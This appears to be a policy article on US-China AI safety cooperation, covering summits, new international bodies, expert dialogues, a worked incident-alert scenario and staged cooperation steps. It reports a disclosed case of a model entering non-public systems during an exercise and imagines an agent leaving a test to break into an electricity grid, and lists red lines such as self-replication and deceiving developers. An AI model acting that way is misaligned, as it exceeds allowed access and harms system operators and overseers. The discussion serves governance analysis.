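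Presidents Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the United States has pared back the summit's agenda, so any result on AI will more likely come from the two presidents than from the G20 as a whole.

None of these texts or statements provides for shared compute, a joint training run or a common benchmark, or commits either government to accept the other's test results. The exchange on testing that Bessent described comes closest, but so far only the American side has announced it.

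### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the United Nations

China is also building an institution without the United States. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Asia Times (2026) describes China's partners as mainly from the Global South.

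The organisation will be based in Shanghai and promote international cooperation on AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's summary of the agreement gives no budget, voting rules or programme of work. Such a body normally comes into being only after enough signatories have ratified the agreement, which can take years.

China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published in July 2025, is a better guide to what the organisation might do. It calls for more data centres, common standards for computing power and help for developing countries. If the organisation did this work, it would resemble the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues proposed, which would bring AI to countries that cannot build it. Members might gain cheap access to Chinese models and chips, and China would gain customers for its technology and votes for its standards.

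In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up two bodies, a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence once a year and is not allowed to tell governments what to do. All UN members can discuss the findings at the dialogue, and the Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly approved the panel's expert members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

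The Chinese organisation and the UN bodies need not duplicate each other much, because writing an annual review of evidence is different work from building data centres. A more serious overlap could develop between the Chinese organisation and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States but not China. None of the five partners that Xinhua names belongs to the network. If each group wrote its own test methods, a company that wanted to sell in both groups' member countries would have to test twice, and governments could not compare the results. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat with a separate satellite system that had its own members, and the two existed side by side for twenty years.

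The groups could avoid this with little effort. The network has published guidance for outside testers, and the Chinese organisation could adopt it without asking anyone's permission. Both could also send their methods to the international standards committee on which the United States and China already sit. Some duplication would still be useful, since a second group of testers might find dangers in languages and uses that the first had neglected.

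### What experts have agreed outside government

Scientists and former officials have produced more detailed texts than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers. In Venice that September they proposed that national AI safety authorities agree on how to register models, report incidents and respond to emergencies. This proposal is far more specific than the channel the presidents announced two years later.

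The Singapore Consensus came from a conference in April 2025, where more than a hundred people from eleven countries, including the United States and China, agreed on priorities for safety research. It sorts the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It also identifies research that competitors have reason to share, such as ways to verify claims and measure risks, but it doesn't commit anyone to fund the research.

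Other talks involve only Americans and Chinese. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026). Each side has published three studies of AI terms. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025) describes the November 2025 round in Dubai, where more than 30 participants worked through specific scenarios and compared what they meant by "loss of control". A separate group of former officials, academics and business people met in Beijing in October 2025 and produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

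Unofficial delegates can agree on more than officials can because they don't have to carry out what they sign. Their texts are therefore weak evidence of what governments will accept, but their scenarios and glossaries would be useful drafts for officials who had to define an AI incident.

### One incident alert, from detection to reply

The presidents agreed that the channel should exist but did not agree on how it would work. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), nobody has made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The public texts also do not cover who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

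OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. An alert might be about an American company's agent doing the same to a Chinese electricity grid.

| Stage | What happens in the example | What the public texts leave undefined |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | At 02:00 the grid's engineers see an intruder using an American cloud company's addresses. At 05:00 the developer realises that its agent has left a test. | Who must watch for incidents |
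| **Report at home** | The developer calls American officials at 09:00. | Whether companies must report, and how fast |
| **Decision** | Officials judge the incident serious enough for an alert. | The threshold, and who decides |
| **Message** | At 11:00 they send the times, the addresses and the systems entered, and confirm that the developer has stopped the agent. | The sender, the receiver and the contents |
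| **Checking** | Chinese engineers compare the message with their own records. | What evidence the sender owes |
| **Reply** | At 15:00 China acknowledges the alert and asks for the agent's full log. | Whether the receiver must reply, and by when |
| **Follow-up** | The developer hands over the log with its trade secrets removed. | Secrecy, compensation and blame |

In one example, the Chinese government knows for nine hours only that someone using American computers has broken into its grid. Christopher LaRoche warns, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Most of the delay in the example comes before the message is ready to send, so a faster telephone line would not help. A common domestic deadline for reporting incidents would do more to shorten the delay. The United States has no known federal deadline for AI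 companies to report incidents, while Chinese rules require reports of larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours.

The receiver also has to believe the message. A government that had deliberately broken into the grid could send the same apology. Matching addresses and times would prove that the sender knew about the intrusion, but not that it was an accident. The agent's log would be stronger evidence, especially if it recorded the original test and the point where the agent left it.

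American and Soviet leaders improved their crisis communication over decades. They set up a hotline in 1963, but agreed only in 1971 to notify each other of accidents that might involve a nuclear explosion. In 1987 they agreed to open centres with permanent staff and standard message formats. China and the United States already have military telephone links, but these have failed when needed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. An AI alert might also have to go through the military channel if the receiving officers had already begun to prepare a response.

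Governments also have a reason to keep quiet. Suppose an alert saves the receiver 10 points of damage and costs the sender 2 in embarrassment and exposed secrets, and that each side has one incident per round. If both report, each gains 8 points a round. If one side hides an incident, it saves 2 points at once but may lose the other's warnings in future. Hiding does not pay if

c < q × w × (b − c) / (1 − w)

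where c is the cost of sending an alert, b is the benefit of receiving one, q is the chance that the other side discovers the secret and stops cooperating for good, and w is the chance that relations last for another round. If w is 0.9, a 3% chance of discovery is enough to keep both sides honest. If w is 0.5, it takes more than 25%.

Disclosures like OpenAI's raise the chance of discovery, because a government cannot hide what a company has published. But the two governments have given each other little reason to expect relations to last. In September they extended their trade truce by only two months, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

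### Six steps, from cheap to costly

Further cooperation could begin with measures that cost little and that either side can stop at any time.

| Step | What must be true first | Sign of success | Sign of failure | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident alerts** | Both sides name duty officers and agree on examples of what counts | Each answers surprise drills within an hour | One side learns of a hidden incident from the press | Security agencies; companies that do not report |
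| **Exchange of test methods** | Each side names a testing body that may talk to the other | Each can reproduce the other's published scores | They exchange only papers that are already public | The White House, which keeps its own framework secret; Chinese ministries |
| **Joint tests** | Both choose open-weight models and share full logs | Remaining differences are no larger than chance | Gaps persist and neither side will explain them | Either government; officials who want scores for publicity |
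| **Accepted test reports** | Several joint tests have agreed, and neutral testers can reach closed models | A regulator skips a test, and random reruns confirm the report | A dangerous flaw gets past both governments | Legislators, regulators and developers who fear theft |
| **Shared safety research** | The sides agree on topics and on who may publish what | Outsiders reproduce the joint results | Findings turn up in weapons or in stronger models | Congress; Chinese authorities that restrict researchers' travel |
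| **Shared compute** | Both governments permit the chips, and inspectors can read the usage logs | The logs match the approved research | Unexplained jobs, or one side cuts off the chips | The US Commerce Department; Beijing; the host country |

The steps are ordered by how much each side could lose if they fail. A government can stop sending alerts after revealing only a few embarrassing facts, but it can't take back the methods a partner has learned through joint research. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes also quotes, suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could hinder even that.

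Officials could start three of the steps at once, since alerts, exchanges of methods and joint tests on open-weight models do not depend on each other. Accepted reports do depend on joint tests, because a regulator needs a record of the two sides' results agreeing before it relies on a rival's. Safety research on older models could begin before either government accepted any report, but American and Chinese government agencies would need a new agreement for it because their science agreement excludes AI. If the governments finished each step before starting the next, and each took a year, they would not share any compute until the sixth year.

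Shared compute comes last more because of politics than price. A cluster of 700 H100-class chips would cost about $12 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. It would fall just under the November export rule's licence threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies, although the rule's other conditions could still apply in some host countries. The cluster would be too small to be much use for secretly building a frontier model, but large enough for many experiments on smaller models. Inspectors could also practise reading its logs.

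Some people would start with a large bargain instead of smaller steps such as exchanging test methods. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States should consider loosening export controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. He reasons that the controls should be open to compromise because they did not stop China from creating powerful AI. Such a bargain would give China a reason to accept inspections that it would never accept in return for an exchange of test methods.

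But the offer may have lost much of its value. China has held back large imports of the H200 chips that the United States already allows it to buy, and Bessent blames the weak orders on China's efforts to develop its own chips. The United States is also moving away from such a bargain, having tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Small steps at least do not require either government to reverse its chip policy.

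Another danger is that the two governments stop after the first step, a warning channel. It makes a good summit announcement, and both presidents could point to it for years without setting a threshold or holding a drill. Fixed dates would make this harder. In Miami, the presidents could name the two offices that will answer alerts and set a date for a first test message. This would require almost no resources and show within weeks whether the offices respond.
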